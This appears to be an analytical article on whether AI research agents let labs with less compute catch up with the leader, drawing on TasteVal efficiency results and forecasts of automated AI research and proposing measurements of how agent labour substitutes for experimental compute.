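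A leader could benefit from having both more agents and better ones. At the recent rate of progress on TasteVal, a model six months behind the frontier would use experimental compute about a quarter as efficiently as a frontier model. If frontier research followed the same trend, a lab with a tenth of the leader's experimental compute and models six months behind would get only a fortieth as much from its experiments. If we compare final results, the six-month lag would lower the lab's results by only about 25%. A follower can also rent a leader's released models, so the leader's advantage depends partly on keeping its best agents in-house.

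Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into the AI Futures Model, which forecasts how automation will affect AI progress. This raised the model's estimate of the chance that better research judgement alone would set off runaway progress from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes skill improves as quickly in large frontier projects as in tasks on one chip.

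### How automation could help a smaller lab

Choosing better experiments is like having more chips to run them on. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had only about 21% more R&D compute than Anthropic. On TasteVal, Opus 5.5 was 34% more efficient than Fable 5.1, another leading Anthropic model. If that difference carried over to a lab's own research, using the better model would more than make up for the compute gap. The error ranges for both models are wide, but when labs are this close in compute, the one with less could plausibly overtake the other because its AI models are better at research.

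A tenfold gap is much harder to close. The smaller lab would need to be ten times as efficient with its experiments as the leader's agents, which is a far higher standard than beating human experts. The smaller lab might manage this for a while by finding a kind of research that needs little testing at scale, as Sutskever hopes to. But it would have to stop the leader from copying its approach and running it on ten times the hardware.

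Automation could also speed up copying. Agents that can read a rival's paper, inspect its open model and repeat its experiments would help any lab that is behind. GPT-6 Astra's partial success with a method it had probably seen before suggests that agents can already do some of this. If copying speeds up as much as invention does, a lead in ideas may last no longer than it does now.

### Measurements that would separate the two

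Measuring how labs divide R&D compute between running agents and running experiments would be useful. If AI labour gets ten times cheaper relative to experiments, then under the formula the ratio of spending on labour to spending on experiments changes by a factor of 10^(σ − 1). That ratio would rise tenfold if σ is 2 and fall by about two thirds if σ is 0.5.

OpenAI's use of agents has recently grown much faster than its total compute. This is only weak evidence that agents can easily substitute for compute-intensive experiments, because the company's researchers are still learning what agents can do, and the agents may be replacing people's work more than experiments. The figures will be more informative once most researchers use agents as much as they want to.

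Researchers could also estimate σ directly by giving the same model different amounts of thinking and experimental compute. Jaffe and Sherburn varied the thinking but kept the limit on experiments at 40 hours. Repeating the tasks with 4, 40 and 400 hours would show whether extra thinking still helps when experiments are scarce. TasteVal measured progress on one chip running one experiment at a time, but a richer lab mostly buys more chips to run side by side, so the tests should also allow many experiments at once. Labs could then check whether the improvements still appear in a large training run.

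If lock-in occurs, labs with less R&D compute would take longer with each new generation of models to reach the leader's previous level, even after allowing for their slower growth in chips. If better experiment choice matters more, compute efficiency should improve fastest at the labs with the best AI researchers, including some with less compute than the leader.

Outsiders can't make that comparison well while labs keep their strongest models private. OpenAI has called for a law requiring AI companies to publish their progress towards automated research. Its September report gives agents' working time and the trend in experiments per researcher. It doesn't give the number of chips used for each, which is needed to estimate how far one can replace the other.
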